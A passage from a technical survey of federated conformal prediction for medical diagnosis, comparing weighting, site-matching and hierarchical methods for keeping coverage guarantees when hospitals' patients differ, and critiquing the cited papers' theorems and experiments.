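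The effective sample size is n/(1 + v), where n is the number of cases and v is the variance of the weights after scaling them to average 1. It equals n when all the weights are equal. Here v is about 2. For a large sample, v approaches the chi-squared divergence between the two patient populations, a standard measure of how much they differ. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves a lower bound showing that the contribution of this divergence to the coverage error is intrinsic to the shift, so a better way of using the same weights would not remove it. The paper also gives a high-probability guarantee, which a hospital obtains by running the weighted method at a suitably raised coverage target.

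### Estimating the weights

In practice, hospitals have to estimate the density ratio, usually by training a classifier to tell the hospitals apart. The classifier uses a patient's features x to estimate the probability g(x) that the patient comes from the target hospital. Each source case then gets the weight g(x)/(1 − g(x)), so a case with g(x) = 0.8 counts four times. Training on different numbers of patients from the two hospitals only multiplies all the weights by a constant. The classifier does not need confirmed diagnoses, so a hospital with many patients but few labelled ones can still train it.

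The difficulty grows with the number of features, as Hore and colleagues note. Medical images pose a particular problem, because a classifier may recognise a hospital by its scanner and so separate the two hospitals almost perfectly. Nearly all the source cases then get weights close to zero, which makes the effective sample size very small, and a better classifier makes this worse. The hospitals could remove the scanner's traces or reduce each image to a few features before estimating the ratio, but they would then have to assume that the outcome probabilities given these reduced features are the same at both hospitals.

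Errors in the weights lower the guarantee in a way that is easiest to see under label shift, where each condition looks the same at every hospital but is more common at some than at others. Plassier, Makni and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift*, give a case with diagnosis y the weight

w(y) = (share of y at the target hospital) / (share of y in the network).

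Angelopoulos and colleagues treat this and covariate shift as two uses of the same weighted procedure. The estimated weights imply a certain mix of diagnoses at the target, and Plassier and colleagues show that the error in this mix can cost at most

R = ½ × (the sum over diagnoses of |true share − implied share|)

in coverage. Suppose that 10% of a small hospital's patients have an embolism, but only one of its 25 labelled cases does, which happens about one time in five. The estimated weights then imply a share of 4%, so R is 6 percentage points and a 90% guarantee drops to 84%. The real loss is usually smaller. If the threshold covers 60% of embolisms and 92% of everything else, the error costs 6% of the 32-point difference, or about 2 points. But a small hospital, which has most to gain from borrowed cases, is also the one with the least reliable estimate of its own mix.

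The network can sometimes avoid the weights by calibrating each diagnosis separately. This stays valid under label shift, so the network can compute each diagnosis's threshold from all sites' cases. Weighting guarantees only overall coverage, but it can still give useful prediction sets when the network has fewer than nine cases of some rare disease.

### Weights from many hospitals at once

When there are several source hospitals, the calibration cases come from different populations, and the exact version of the weighting formula requires a sum over every ordering of the cases, which is impossible to compute for more than a handful. In the label-shift paper, Plassier and colleagues avoid this sum by calibrating on a random subsample of up to half the cases, drawn so that it behaves like a sample from the network mixture. They prove that, with the right weights, coverage is then within a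 stated distance of 1 − α.

For ten hospitals with 100 cases each, and no diagnosis more than twice as common at the target as in the network, this distance is 32 percentage points. With 1,000 cases each, it is 3.7 points. The bound also gets worse when the network includes hospitals with very few cases. It supports the method for large networks, but for a small one, almost all the evidence has to come from experiments.

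*Efficient Conformal Prediction under Data Heterogeneity* (Plassier, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2023) handles covariate shift with a simpler formula that uses all the cases. The weight of a case is the density of its features at the target site divided by their density in the network as a whole. Each hospital passes its images through the inner layers of the shared model, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the outputs for each label, and sends the means, covariances and label shares to the others. Each hospital can then compute the weights of its own cases. The paper proves that, if the weights are exact and do not vary too much, coverage is close to the intended level with high probability, and the error shrinks like 1/√N for N cases in the network.

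Both methods find the threshold by federated optimisation, in which the hospitals repeatedly adjust a common value to reduce the quantile-regression penalty from the previous section. This takes several rounds of communication. The exact weighted threshold depends on the new patient's own weight, so it would need a new optimisation for every patient. The covariate-shift method leaves out that weight and uses one threshold for everybody at the target hospital. Leaving it out also removes the safeguard that gave an unusual patient a list of every diagnosis.

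Calibrating with weighted data from another source can give a hospital somewhat steadier coverage than calibrating alone. In a small simulation by Plassier and colleagues, the target had 20 cases of its own, and another source had 80. Calibrating on the 20 gave coverage of 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points. Using all 100 with weights gave coverage of 91.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. Using all 100 without weights gave coverage of only 81.8%, so weighting corrected the error that pooling had introduced.

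The ImageNet experiment in the same paper had 20 simulated sites, half of them with blurred images. Weighted calibration reached the target coverage at every level of blur. Its coverage varied less than that of local calibration, and its sets were slightly smaller on average. Each site used 50 images for calibration and another 500 to fit the densities, so the comparison favours weighting only when those 500 are unlabelled. If a hospital had confirmed diagnoses for them, it could calibrate locally on all 550 cases, which would reduce the standard deviation of its coverage from 4.1 to 1.3 percentage points.

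Label-shift weighting fell short of its 95% coverage target in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, in which the six sites used different models. On average, it covered 81% of skin lesions, 68% of blood cells and 90% of tissue images. The method assumes that all sites share one model, so that a score of 0.8 means the same thing everywhere, which may explain much of the shortfall.

### A personalised threshold from weighted sites

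Vejling and colleagues combine weighting with the quantile of quantiles, so that it can handle sites with different patients. Their method, called PFWCP, sets a threshold for one target hospital:

1. For every other hospital, the network trains a classifier that separates its patients from the target's. Federated learning makes this possible without moving the records.
2. Each hospital weights its calibration scores and computes its effective sample size. The target's own cases all have a weight of 1.
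3. When a new patient arrives, the target sends out the patient's weights. Each hospital returns a weighted threshold at a level 1 − β.
4. The server ranks the thresholds and counts each in proportion to its hospital's effective sample size. It picks the one at level 1 − τ.

If the target has 100 cases and another hospital has the 100 cases from the earlier example, the other hospital's threshold counts about a third as much as the target's. To choose β and τ, the server simulates the coverage of each hospital's threshold. It uses the same Beta distributions as for a hospital calibrating alone, with the effective sample size in place of the number of cases.

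The guarantee holds only in the limit, as every hospital's calibration set grows, and only if the density ratios are exact and neither very large nor close to zero. In that limit the Beta distributions narrow to a single point, so the theorem gives little information about how well they describe 100 real cases, which the high-probability version depends on.

The experiments are more informative. They used nine datasets, none of them medical, with 11 sites, each with 50 training and 100 calibration cases. The table shows the range across datasets for a 90% coverage target. The typical error is the average distance between the coverage of the threshold in use and 90%.

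| Method | Average coverage | Typical error | Set size compared with local calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local calibration | 89.2% to 89.8% | 2.5 to 2.7 points | – |
| Covariate-shift weighting (Plassier and colleagues) | 85.2% to 92.3% | 1.3 to 6.5 points | 4% smaller to 15% larger |
| PFWCP, new threshold for each patient | 90.3% to 92.0% | 1.6 to 2.9 points | 1% to 11% larger |
| PFWCP, one message per site in advance | 88.2% to 90.3% | 1.4 to 2.8 points | 6% smaller to 2% larger |

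PFWCP was the only one of these methods to average at least 90% coverage on every dataset. Averaged over the nine datasets, its typical coverage error was 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for local calibration. If all 11 sites had similar patients, pooling their 1,100 scores would have reduced the error to about 0.7 points. Differences between the sites and errors in the weights removed most of the benefit of using the other ten sites' data. PFWCP's prediction sets were also no smaller than those from local calibration, partly because its coverage was higher.

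The local results look slightly worse than they should. With 100 cases, the correct rank is the 91st, which gives 90.1% coverage on average, so the experiments seem to have used a somewhat lower rank. The local high-probability results also look too low. The aim was at least 90% coverage with 90% confidence, and local calibration achieved that coverage in 85% to 87% of draws. The exact binomial rule would use the 95th smallest score and succeed in 94% of draws. PFWCP succeeded in 86% to 99%, and fell short of the required confidence on two of the nine datasets.

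The version that needs only one message per site in advance is much easier to run, but it averaged less than 90% coverage on six of the nine datasets. On one dataset, it met the high-probability requirement in only 64% of draws. A hospital with 100 labelled cases and a correct local rule has little reason to adopt either version. A hospital with 15 or 20 cases could gain more, but these experiments did not include such small sites.

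### When everything differs between hospitals

Hospitals may differ in their patients, in how common each disease is and in how diseases relate to the recorded features, for instance because they define a diagnosis differently. Density ratios for features alone cannot correct for all these differences. In *Valid and Efficient Uncertainty Quantification for Federated Joint Shift*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) weight the scores directly. The server builds a compressed summary of the score distribution across the network, and each site compares its own scores with the summary to obtain weights. Since coverage depends only on scores, the ratio between two score distributions accounts for all these differences. This ratio is also one-dimensional, so it is far easier to estimate than a ratio between distributions of images.

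Shi and colleagues prove that coverage at the sites reaches the target up to an error of order √ε + 1/√n, where ε comes from the compression and n is the number of calibration samples. In four experiments, their method kept its coverage and was 12.6% more efficient than the strongest competitor.

A hospital needs labelled cases to compute the weights, because it compares the scores of its confirmed diagnoses with the summary. It could instead calibrate directly on these cases and get an average guarantee with no error term. The method's 1/√n term is 10 percentage points at n = 100, before multiplying by any constant. Since its guarantee is no stronger, the reason to use the method would be smaller or steadier sets.

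### Averaged thresholds do not protect each site

Nguyen and colleagues propose a much simpler method, FedWQ-CP, which averages the sites' thresholds and weights each site by its number of calibration cases. They report coverage near or above the target at every site, and smaller prediction sets than the other federated methods they compared.

This cannot be a general guarantee. Suppose the general hospital, with a threshold of 0.60, has 80% of the calibration cases, and the referral hospital, with a threshold of 0.95, has 20%. The weighted average is 0.67. Unless all the thresholds are equal, the average is always below the largest, so the hospital with the hardest patients gets a threshold that is too low for its own cases.

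None of the theorems gives a lower bound on coverage at a particular hospital. One splits the coverage error into the error of a pooled threshold and the extra error from averaging, but such a split is possible for any threshold. Another bounds the distance between the averaged and pooled thresholds by how much the hospitals' thresholds differ, so it is useful only if the hospitals' thresholds nearly agree. The limit theorem assumes that the averaged and pooled thresholds converge and that the populations do too.

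The experiments measure something narrower than "agent-level coverage" suggests, because they test every site's model on one common set. All six simulated sites trained on the same data, then calibrated on different selections of images. A result of 95% for a site means that its model, with the common threshold, covers 95% of the common test set. A referral hospital would want the figure for its own patients, who may differ considerably from those in the test set.

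On this common set, with a 95% target, FedWQ-CP covered 96.8% of skin lesions, 98.2% of blood cells and 95.0% of tissue images. Its prediction sets held an average of 3.5 of seven, 3.1 of eight and 4.8 of eight labels, respectively. Local thresholds gave larger sets, averaging 3.9, 4.0 and 5.2 labels, with slightly higher coverage. These results show how a common threshold behaves with different models, but they do not measure coverage at each site.

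The table compares the methods for a network whose hospitals differ. The set sizes come from different experiments and are only a rough guide.

| Method | Main assumption | Guarantee at a given site | Communication for calibration | Typical set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own threshold | New patients resemble the site's own cases | Exact | None | Suited to the site, but unstable with few cases |
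| Largest threshold | The same at every site, and one shared score | Exact, also for any mix of sites | One round | Too large at easy sites |
| Union of the sites' sets (Yang and Jin) | The same at every site; models may differ | Exact, also for any mix of sites | Each site's p-values or thresholds | Larger than any single site's set |
| MDCP (Yang and Jin) | The same at every site; pooled training data | Exact, also for any mix of sites | Each site's p-values or thresholds | 34% smaller than the union in simulations |
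| Label-shift weighting (Plassier and colleagues) | Each condition looks the same everywhere | Approximate; weaker if the weights are wrong | Several rounds | Depends on the diagnosis mix |
| Covariate-shift weighting (Plassier and colleagues) | The same features imply the same outcome probabilities | Approximate; weaker if the weights are wrong | Several rounds | 4% smaller to 15% larger than local sets |
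| PFWCP (Vejling and colleagues) | As for covariate-shift weighting | Only in the limit, with exact weights | One exchange per patient, or one in advance with less reliable coverage | 1% to 11% larger than local sets with an exchange per patient |
| Score weighting (Shi and colleagues) | Enough labelled cases to estimate score ratios | Approximate | A summary of scores | 12.6% more efficient than the strongest competitor |
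| FedWQ-CP (Nguyen and colleagues) | The sites' thresholds nearly agree | None for a finite number of cases | One round | 6% to 23% smaller than local sets on three medical image datasets |

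## Matching each patient to the most similar sites

Under the largest-threshold rule, one referral hospital can lengthen everyone's lists. TrustFed limits this by choosing which hospitals' thresholds to consider for each new patient.

### How TrustFed sets a patient's threshold

After federated training, the network freezes the shared model. The rest of the method has four steps:

1. Each site computes its own split conformal threshold from its calibration cases. The score is one minus the model's probability for the diagnosis.
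2. Each site also builds a feature bank, which holds the model's internal features for every calibration case. These are a list of numbers that the model computes from the image.
3. When a new patient arrives, the patient's features go out to all the sites, which discloses something about the patient. Each site returns one number, the distance from these features to the closest case in its bank.
4. The server picks the N sites with the smallest distances and uses the largest of their thresholds.

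Suppose a general hospital, a city hospital and a referral hospital have thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.95. The general hospital is the most similar site to the first section's patient with shortness of breath, followed by the city hospital. With N = 1, the list contains only pneumonia. With N = 2, the threshold is 0.75 and the list contains pneumonia and heart failure. With N = 3, TrustFed becomes the largest-threshold rule and the list contains all four diagnoses.

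The last step takes an ordinary maximum, so a site counts either fully or not at all, although Kumar and colleagues call it "soft-nearest" aggregation. They also tried measuring distance between the images' raw pixels, which matched patients to sites less accurately and took more computation.

Their justification is that a patient is approximately exchangeable with calibration cases that have similar features. However, a selected site's threshold is computed from all its cases, not just the similar ones. For example, a referral hospital may have treated one ordinary case of pneumonia that closely resembles the new patient's, but its threshold still reflects its many difficult cases.

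### What a correct match guarantees

Kumar and colleagues present TrustFed as the first federated method with finite-sample coverage guarantees for hospitals that differ, but they do not prove a coverage theorem. A partial guarantee is easy to derive. Take a patient from site j, which belongs to the network and has its own threshold τⱼ. If TrustFed selects site j, the threshold it uses is at least τⱼ. It can then miss the true diagnosis only if that diagnosis has a score above τⱼ, which happens with probability at most α. If TrustFed leaves out site j, assume the worst, a certain miss. Together,

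P(miss) ≤ α + P(TrustFed leaves out site j).

This holds however the hospitals differ, even though the selection depends on both the patient and the calibration cases. If TrustFed selects the patient's own site 95% of the time, coverage is guaranteed to be at least 85% when the target is 90%. The actual loss of coverage is usually smaller, because a wrong match causes an extra miss only when the score is above the selected threshold but not above τⱼ.

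A network can estimate the last term without any diagnoses, using only the features of recent patients and the hospital each came from. If TrustFed leaves out the right hospital for 2% of patients, the sites could calibrate for 92% coverage and get a guarantee of about 90%. Kumar and colleagues instead choose the smallest N at which measured coverage reaches the target with a small margin. This requires labelled cases, and if the same cases are also used to test the method, the measured coverage partly reflects the tuning.

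A hospital that knows a patient is its own can skip the matching and use its own threshold, which removes the last term from the bound. It could also add its own threshold to those that TrustFed selects, but this may make the list longer and cannot make it shorter.

Measuring the distance to the closest case favours big hospitals. In the earlier network, a teaching hospital has 5,000 calibration cases and four clinics have 20 each. If features have the same distribution everywhere, the closest case is at a particular clinic with probability 20/5,080, or 0.4%. With N = 1, TrustFed almost never selects a clinic patient's own clinic, and with N = 2 it does about one time in four. This is harmless if scores also have the same distribution everywhere. But if a clinic defines a disease differently, its scores can be higher even though its images look the same, and its patients will usually get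 a threshold that is too low.

TrustFed also does not help a site that has too few calibration cases to set a finite threshold. Any patient TrustFed matches to that site gets a list of every possible diagnosis.

### How well features identify a hospital

The features a network extracts from real hospital images can reveal where each image comes from. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten large networks pretrained on tissue images, using 2,000 image patches of five cancer types from five medical centres, which differ in staining and equipment. From the features of one network, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the centre 99% of the time and the cancer type 83%. Virchow2 was the only network for which an image's 50 nearest neighbours shared its cancer type more often than its centre. Even from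 Virchow2's features, the classifier identified the centre 96% of the time and the cancer type 79%.

de Jong and colleagues got lower accuracy when they classified by nearest neighbours, which is closer to what TrustFed does. The patches also came from only 200 slides. If patches from one slide fell on both sides of the cross-validation, the accuracy for new patients would be lower still.

If features identify the hospital this well, TrustFed will nearly always select the patient's own site. Its guarantee is then almost as strong as local calibration's, but the matching achieves little. With N = 1, it mostly returns the threshold the hospital already had. With N = 2, it adds a second hospital, perhaps the one with the most similar stain or scanner, but that similarity may have little to do with how difficult the patients' cases are.

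### TrustFed's results

Kumar and colleagues tested TrustFed on over 430,000 images from six datasets in MedMNIST, a public collection that Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) describe in *MedMNIST v2*. The datasets are not divided by hospital, so the researchers split each one into simulated sites, with four for the blood cell dataset. In the main test, the sites had different mixes of labels.

The test is narrower than the number of images suggests. More than half of the images show kidney cells from three tissue specimens, and the abdominal images come from 201 CT scans. Only on the skin and retina datasets does the model diagnose a disease or grade its severity. On the others, it identifies a type of cell or tissue, or the organ in the picture. MedMNIST v2 shrinks its images to 28 × 28 pixels, and Yang and colleagues warn that it is not intended for clinical use.

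The table shows coverage and the mean number of labels per set at a 90% target. "Pooled scores" means using one threshold computed from all sites' scores together.

| Images | Possible labels | N | Pooled scores | Local thresholds | TrustFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 8 | 1 | 89%, 2.22 | 90%, 2.23 | 90%, 2.24 |
| Retina | 5 | 2 | 89%, 2.82 | 89%, 2.63 | 92%, 3.34 |
| Abdominal CT | 11 | 2 | 89%, 2.19 | 90%, 1.76 | 93%, 2.16 |
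| Skin lesions | 7 | 2 | 89%, 2.12 | 89%, 1.88 | 91%, 2.51 |
| Colon tissue | 9 | 1 | 94%, 3.26 | 94%, 3.56 | 93%, 3.53 |
| Kidney cells | 8 | 2 | 90%, 4.84 | 90%, 3.66 | 92%, 4.44 |

TrustFed's coverage was between 90% and 93% on every dataset. Its prediction sets were larger than those from local thresholds on five of the six datasets and larger than those from pooled scores on four. On the abdominal and kidney images, it had higher coverage and smaller sets than pooling, so it did better there than a single threshold for the whole network.

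Most of the difference between TrustFed and local calibration comes from the second neighbour. TrustFed gave almost the same results as local thresholds on the two datasets where it used one neighbour (N = 1). On the four with N = 2, its coverage was two or three percentage points higher and its prediction sets were 21% to 34% larger.

Local calibration with a slightly higher target might have matched TrustFed's coverage with fewer labels per set. On the skin images, raising the local target from 80% to 90% raised coverage from 85% to 89% and added 0.17 labels per set. Switching from local thresholds to TrustFed raised coverage by another two points and added 0.63 labels. Each further point of coverage usually requires more added labels than the last, so this comparison is only suggestive, but the difference is large.

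TrustFed reached the 80% coverage target on all six datasets. Pooled scores fell short on four, with coverage as low as 76%, and local thresholds fell short only on the retina images, at 79%. TrustFed was much more cautious than necessary on the skin and kidney images, where its coverage was 88%.

Kumar and colleagues also ran a test in which the sites had the same mix of labels but different numbers of images. At a 90% target, all three methods gave one label per image on the blood, abdominal and colon datasets. On the other three datasets, TrustFed gave the largest sets, as expected since it takes the larger of two similar thresholds.

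In this second test, they report that the nearest site was usually the right one and that the nearest two or three nearly always included it. If the images were otherwise divided at random, their features could not reveal the site, and matching would succeed often only if one site had most of the images. That success is little evidence of how well TrustFed would match patients in a real network.

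The tables give one coverage figure per dataset, so they do not show whether TrustFed protects the hardest site better than a pooled threshold does. Some of the differences are also small compared with sampling error. MedMNIST's standard retina test set has 400 images, so a 90% coverage estimate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

These results support a modest version of the TrustFed claim. The method reached its coverage target without any site disclosing its list of scores, though it was somewhat overcautious. But local thresholds don't need central data either. Their coverage was at most one percentage point below the 90% target, their sets were usually smaller, and they have a proven guarantee for patients whose site is known.

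### Matching with a proven bound

Hore and colleagues also match each patient to a site, but they prove how much coverage the matching can cost. Their method, multi-source randomly localized conformal prediction (MS-RLCP), assumes covariate shift, but each site can train its own model and choose its own score. For a new patient with features x, the method works as follows:

1. It adds random noise to x, which gives a nearby point x̃.
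2. Each site measures how many of its training cases lie near x̃, as a share of its total. Closer cases count more. The method selects the site with the highest result.
3. The selected site weights its calibration cases by how close they are to x̃. As in the weighted method for covariate shift, the patient's own weight goes to an infinite score.
4. The site uses its weighted threshold to make the patient's prediction set.

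Adding noise makes the weights exact. Let f(x) be the density of patient features at the selected site, which the site's calibration cases follow, and let H(x, x̃) be the density with which the noise moves x to x̃. Given the noisy point x̃, the features of a new patient from the same site have a density proportional to f(x)H(x, x̃). Dividing by f(x) leaves H(x, x̃), up to a constant, and the network knows H because it chose the noise. Weighting the calibration cases by H therefore gives coverage of at least 1 − α around every x̃, without a classifier to estimate density ratios.

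Selecting a site does not invalidate this argument, because the selection uses only x̃ and the training cases. TrustFed, by contrast, selects sites using the same calibration cases it uses to set the sites' thresholds.

The remaining difficulty is that the patient may come from a different population than the selected site's. Within a small neighbourhood of x̃, the two populations may still have different mixes of patients. For noise that is uniform within a radius h, Hore and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

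1 − α − 1/n − 2Lh(1 + 2G/B) − P(no site has more than a share τ of its patients within h of x̃),

where n is the size of the smallest training set. The other constants compare populations with an *envelope*, which takes the highest density that any site has for each patient profile and rescales the result into a distribution. B is the total before rescaling, which is 1 if all sites are alike and equals the number of sites if they have no patients in common. L limits how quickly each population's density changes relative to the envelope, and G is the highest such relative density for the new patient's population. That population need not be a mixture of the sites, as long as some site has patients of every kind in it.

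The bound shows which factors matter, but a hospital network can hardly use it for planning. The required share is τ = 2√(2 ln(2Kn)/n) for K sites with n training cases each. With ten sites, τ is about 19% for 2,500 training cases per site and 78% for 100. Even with 2,500 cases, the radius must be large enough to include about a fifth of some site's patients, which is hardly a local neighbourhood. A large radius also increases the loss through the term 2Lh(1 + 2G/B).

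Hore and colleagues also prove that, under further smoothness conditions, coverage for each exact patient profile approaches the target as the data grow and the radius shrinks. The number of cases within the radius must also keep growing, which requires much more data when there are many features. With 16 features, halving the radius takes about 65,000 times as many cases to keep the same number within it.

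#### How the method performed

In simulations with ten sources, five features and 5,000 cases per source, MS-RLCP's coverage stayed close to the 90% target even when the test population was not a mixture of the sources. Applying the same local method at every source and combining the results by the largest or the average p-value gave coverage close to 100% and much longer intervals. MS-RLCP worked better under a shifted test population when the sources differed from one another, because together they represented more kinds of patients. Its coverage then stayed near the target, whereas with sources that were all alike it rose above the target and the intervals were longer. The simulations were designed to satisfy the covariate-shift assumption.

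The tests on real data were less favourable. For satellite images from five world regions, with 62 possible labels, coverage averaged 88.6% and the median set had about seven labels. Coverage was lowest in Asia and Europe, even though the sets there were larger. Hore and colleagues also predicted how much Americans use medical services, treating white and non-white people as two sources. Across three survey panels, coverage was 89.4% to 89.8% overall, 90.1% to 90.8% for non-white people and 88.1% to 88.3% for white people. These shortfalls are small, and coverage stayed stable when the share of white people in the test set varied from 0% to 100%.

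Both experiments pooled some data. Hore and colleagues trained a shared image network on 40% of the satellite images from all regions and used pooled data to reduce the network's features to 16. They also standardised the medical features with pooled training data. A group of hospitals would have to replace these steps with federated ones, since distances are meaningful only if all sites compute features the same way.

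The noise also means that a doctor who runs the method twice for the same patient may get two different lists, because x̃ changes each time. The network could store the first draw for each patient, but the list would still depend partly on chance.

### Adapting the sets to individual patients

Exact coverage for every individual patient is impossible without assumptions about the data. *Federated Conditional Conformal Prediction via Generative Models* tries to approximate it with Fed-CCP, a method for predicting numerical outcomes. The hospitals jointly train a generative model, such as a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is a neural network that converts a patient's features and outcome into a point in a reference space, where every coordinate should follow an independent bell curve, and can convert that point back into the original values. An extra input, drawn from a distribution specific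 to each hospital, lets one model serve hospitals with different patients.

Fed-CCP builds prediction intervals in the reference space and translates them back into real outcomes. It calibrates them using only artificial samples from the reference distribution, so calibration needs no patient data. But because the reference coordinates are independent, the best 90% interval for the outcome coordinate is about ±1.645 standard deviations for every patient, so all the information about real patients is in the generative model.

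The coverage argument requires this model to map patients exactly onto the reference distribution. If the mapping is inexact, coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the distribution of mapped patients and the reference distribution. Calibration cannot detect this error because it uses no real outcomes.

Even an exact map does not guarantee coverage for each patient. For example, suppose one feature x and one outcome y follow independent standard bell curves. A map that sends (x, y) to (y, −x) is reversible and leaves their joint distribution unchanged, but the second reference coordinate, which should represent the outcome, now depends only on the feature. Translating the 90% interval back gives all possible outcomes if x is between −1.645 and 1.645, and an empty set otherwise. Average coverage is 90%, but each patient's coverage is either 100% or 0%. The paper's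 proof requires only that the map be reversible; to rule this problem out, the transformed features must also depend only on the original features, not on the outcome.

The experiments used real hospital data, from the intensive-care databases MIMIC-IV and eICU and two collaborating hospitals, and data on insurance, sensors, traffic and epidemics. Fed-CCP's average coverage was close to 90% in all five fields, with relatively small sets. The same interval method without the generative model often fell short of 90%. The experiments did not measure coverage for individual patients or kinds of patients. Small average set size served as the sign of adaptation, but a method can also make its sets smaller by covering difficult patients less often. The experiments also did not compare Fed-CCP with intervals that each hospital calibrated on its own cases.

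With such local calibration, a hospital would no longer depend on an exact map. It could use the generative model to define a score and then set the threshold with its own labelled patients. Errors in the model would make the intervals less well adapted, but the average guarantee would still hold.

*Personalized Federated Conformal Prediction with Localization* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how scores are distributed among patients with given features, combining the hospital's own estimate with one that other hospitals help to train. It then replaces each score with the estimated share of similar patients who have a lower score, because an error of 10 units might be ordinary for a patient whose outcome is hard to predict but exceptional for one whose outcome is easy to predict. The hospital calibrates these adjusted scores on its own cases, so its average guarantee is exact.

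In one experiment, on crime data, the target site had only 75 cases. Help from other sites reduced the error in coverage for individual cases and the mean interval length, compared with adjusting the scores from local data alone. The improvement grew as the number of helping sites rose from one to seven. Average coverage was close to 90% on the real datasets, which also included skin lesions.

Vejling and colleagues note that this approach avoids calibrating on other populations, but that the amount of local data limits its efficiency. The other hospitals improve the score but add no calibration cases, so a site with too few of its own still gets no finite threshold.

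## Extending the guarantee to a site outside the network

A hospital that installs the network's model later has sent nothing to the server and may have no labelled cases. TrustFed's partial guarantee does not apply to its patients, because TrustFed can select only sites in the network. Extending a guarantee to such a hospital requires an assumption that links it to the existing members. One such assumption is that hospitals are drawn from a common pool, as ordinary conformal prediction assumes of patients.

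### Hospitals as draws from a population of hospitals

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, developed the first prediction sets of this kind for a new group. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, call the underlying condition *hierarchical exchangeability*. It requires that the order of the hospitals carries no information, so the new hospital could just as well have been any of the existing ones, and that the order of the patients within each hospital carries none either. Hospitals may otherwise differ by any amount. For example, large hospitals may have harder patients than small ones, as long as the same is true of the pool the new hospital comes from.

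The condition would hold if the network's hospitals and the new one were picked at random from a national register, but real networks form by invitation. If only academic centres joined, the condition may well hold for another academic centre, but it does not hold for a rural clinic. A network with both kinds of hospital could calibrate separately for each kind, but it would need enough hospitals of each.

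A hospital's region can also affect whether the guarantee extends to it. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (Amiri Shahbazi, Baheri and Azadeh-Fard, 2026) analyses how long patients stayed at 3,793 US hospitals and attributes 40.8% of the variance to the census region, 12.5% to the hospital and the rest to the patient. A network confined to one region would be a poor guide to hospitals in another, unless its model already accounts for the regional differences. The guarantee depends on the scores, so regional differences in outcomes don't weaken it if the model predicts outcomes equally well everywhere.

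A new hospital cannot check the condition without labelled cases of its own.

### Giving every hospital the same weight

The simplest valid method in Dunn and colleagues' paper draws one patient at random from each of the K calibration hospitals and ignores the other patients. These K patients and the new one are exchangeable, so the ordinary rank argument applies with n = K. A 90% target therefore needs at least nine hospitals, even if each has 10,000 labelled cases.

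Ignoring nearly all the data makes the threshold depend heavily on which patients happen to be drawn. Hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP), the method of Lee and colleagues, uses every case. Each calibration hospital gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), which it shares equally among its patients. The new hospital also gets 1/(K + 1), but its scores are unknown, so its whole share sits at infinity. The threshold is the smallest value t for which

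(1/(K + 1)) × (the sum over hospitals of the share of scores that are at most t) ≥ 1 − α.

A teaching hospital with 5,000 cases and a clinic with 20 get equal weight here, because the next patient comes from a new hospital that is equally likely to resemble either one. Each of the clinic's patients therefore carries 250 times as much weight as one of the teaching hospital's. The methods for a network mixture instead weight each site by its share of patients, because the next patient comes from a site already in the network.

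If the new hospital's scores were also known, all K + 1 hospitals would have scores, and the new patient would be like one drawn by picking a hospital at random and then a patient within it. The threshold at level 1 − α of this full weighted list would cover such a patient with probability at least 1 − α. Replacing the new hospital's scores with infinity can only raise the threshold, so coverage still reaches the target. If no two scores are equal, coverage exceeds the target by at most 2/(K + 1).

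The finite scores carry only K/(K + 1) of the weight, so the threshold must sit at level (1 − α)(K + 1)/K among them. For a 90% target, this gives:

| Calibration hospitals | Level of the threshold among the observed scores |
|---|---|
| 8 | none; every answer is admitted |
| 9 | 100% |
| 10 | 99% |
| 20 | 94.5% |
| 50 | 91.8% |
| 100 | 90.9% |

Adding patients at each hospital does not change these levels. With nine hospitals, the threshold is the highest score of any patient in the network, so one badly misjudged case can raise it enough to fill every patient's list.

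The hospitals in the table must also have had no part in training the model. A model fits the hospitals it was trained on better than a new hospital, even on patients left out of training. Lee and colleagues therefore assign whole groups to either training or calibration. If 20 hospitals train a model together by federated learning, none of them can calibrate it for a newcomer in this way. If ten of them train it and the other ten calibrate it, the threshold is at the 99% level. A network that buys a finished model can use all its hospitals for calibration.

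#### What the correction costs

Dunn and colleagues also proposed averaging the groups' score distributions without reserving a share for the new group, and proved that coverage approaches the target as the number of groups grows. Lee and colleagues show that this method is HCP at a slightly lower target, so its coverage is at least (1 − α)K/(K + 1) for any number of groups K. With 20 hospitals and a 90% target, this lower bound is 85.7%. Another method, double conformal prediction, computes a threshold within each group and then a high threshold across groups, allowing half the error at each stage.

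Lee and colleagues compared the four methods in simulations with an 80% target. The table shows coverage and mean interval width.

| Method | 10 calibration groups of 2 cases | 50 calibration groups of 5 cases |
|---|---|---|
| HCP | 85.5%, 5.42 | 81.3%, 3.84 |
| Averaged distributions | 76.6%, 4.36 | 79.5%, 3.69 |
| One case per group | 81.8%, 4.82 | 80.5%, 3.85 |
| Double conformal | 89.4%, 5.75 | 96.3%, 6.34 |

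With 50 groups, the share at infinity widens the intervals only slightly. With ten groups, the intervals are 24% wider than those from averaging, but averaging falls short of the target coverage.

In practice, ordinary calibration can do well at new hospitals without any such correction. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths in hospital from intensive-care records at 82 US hospitals. Each of its ten rounds used different hospitals for training, calibration and testing, with about nine for calibration. With one threshold computed from all the calibration patients together, the prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% to 89.8% of patients at the test hospitals, depending on the model, against a target of 90%. With nine calibration hospitals, HCP would have used the highest of more than 10,000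 scores as its threshold, so almost every set would have contained both death and survival.

Those figures are averages over many test hospitals. You et al. point out that pooling patients lets high coverage at one hospital offset low coverage at another. HCP has the same limitation, because its guarantee is for one patient at a randomly drawn hospital.

### Covering a whole new hospital

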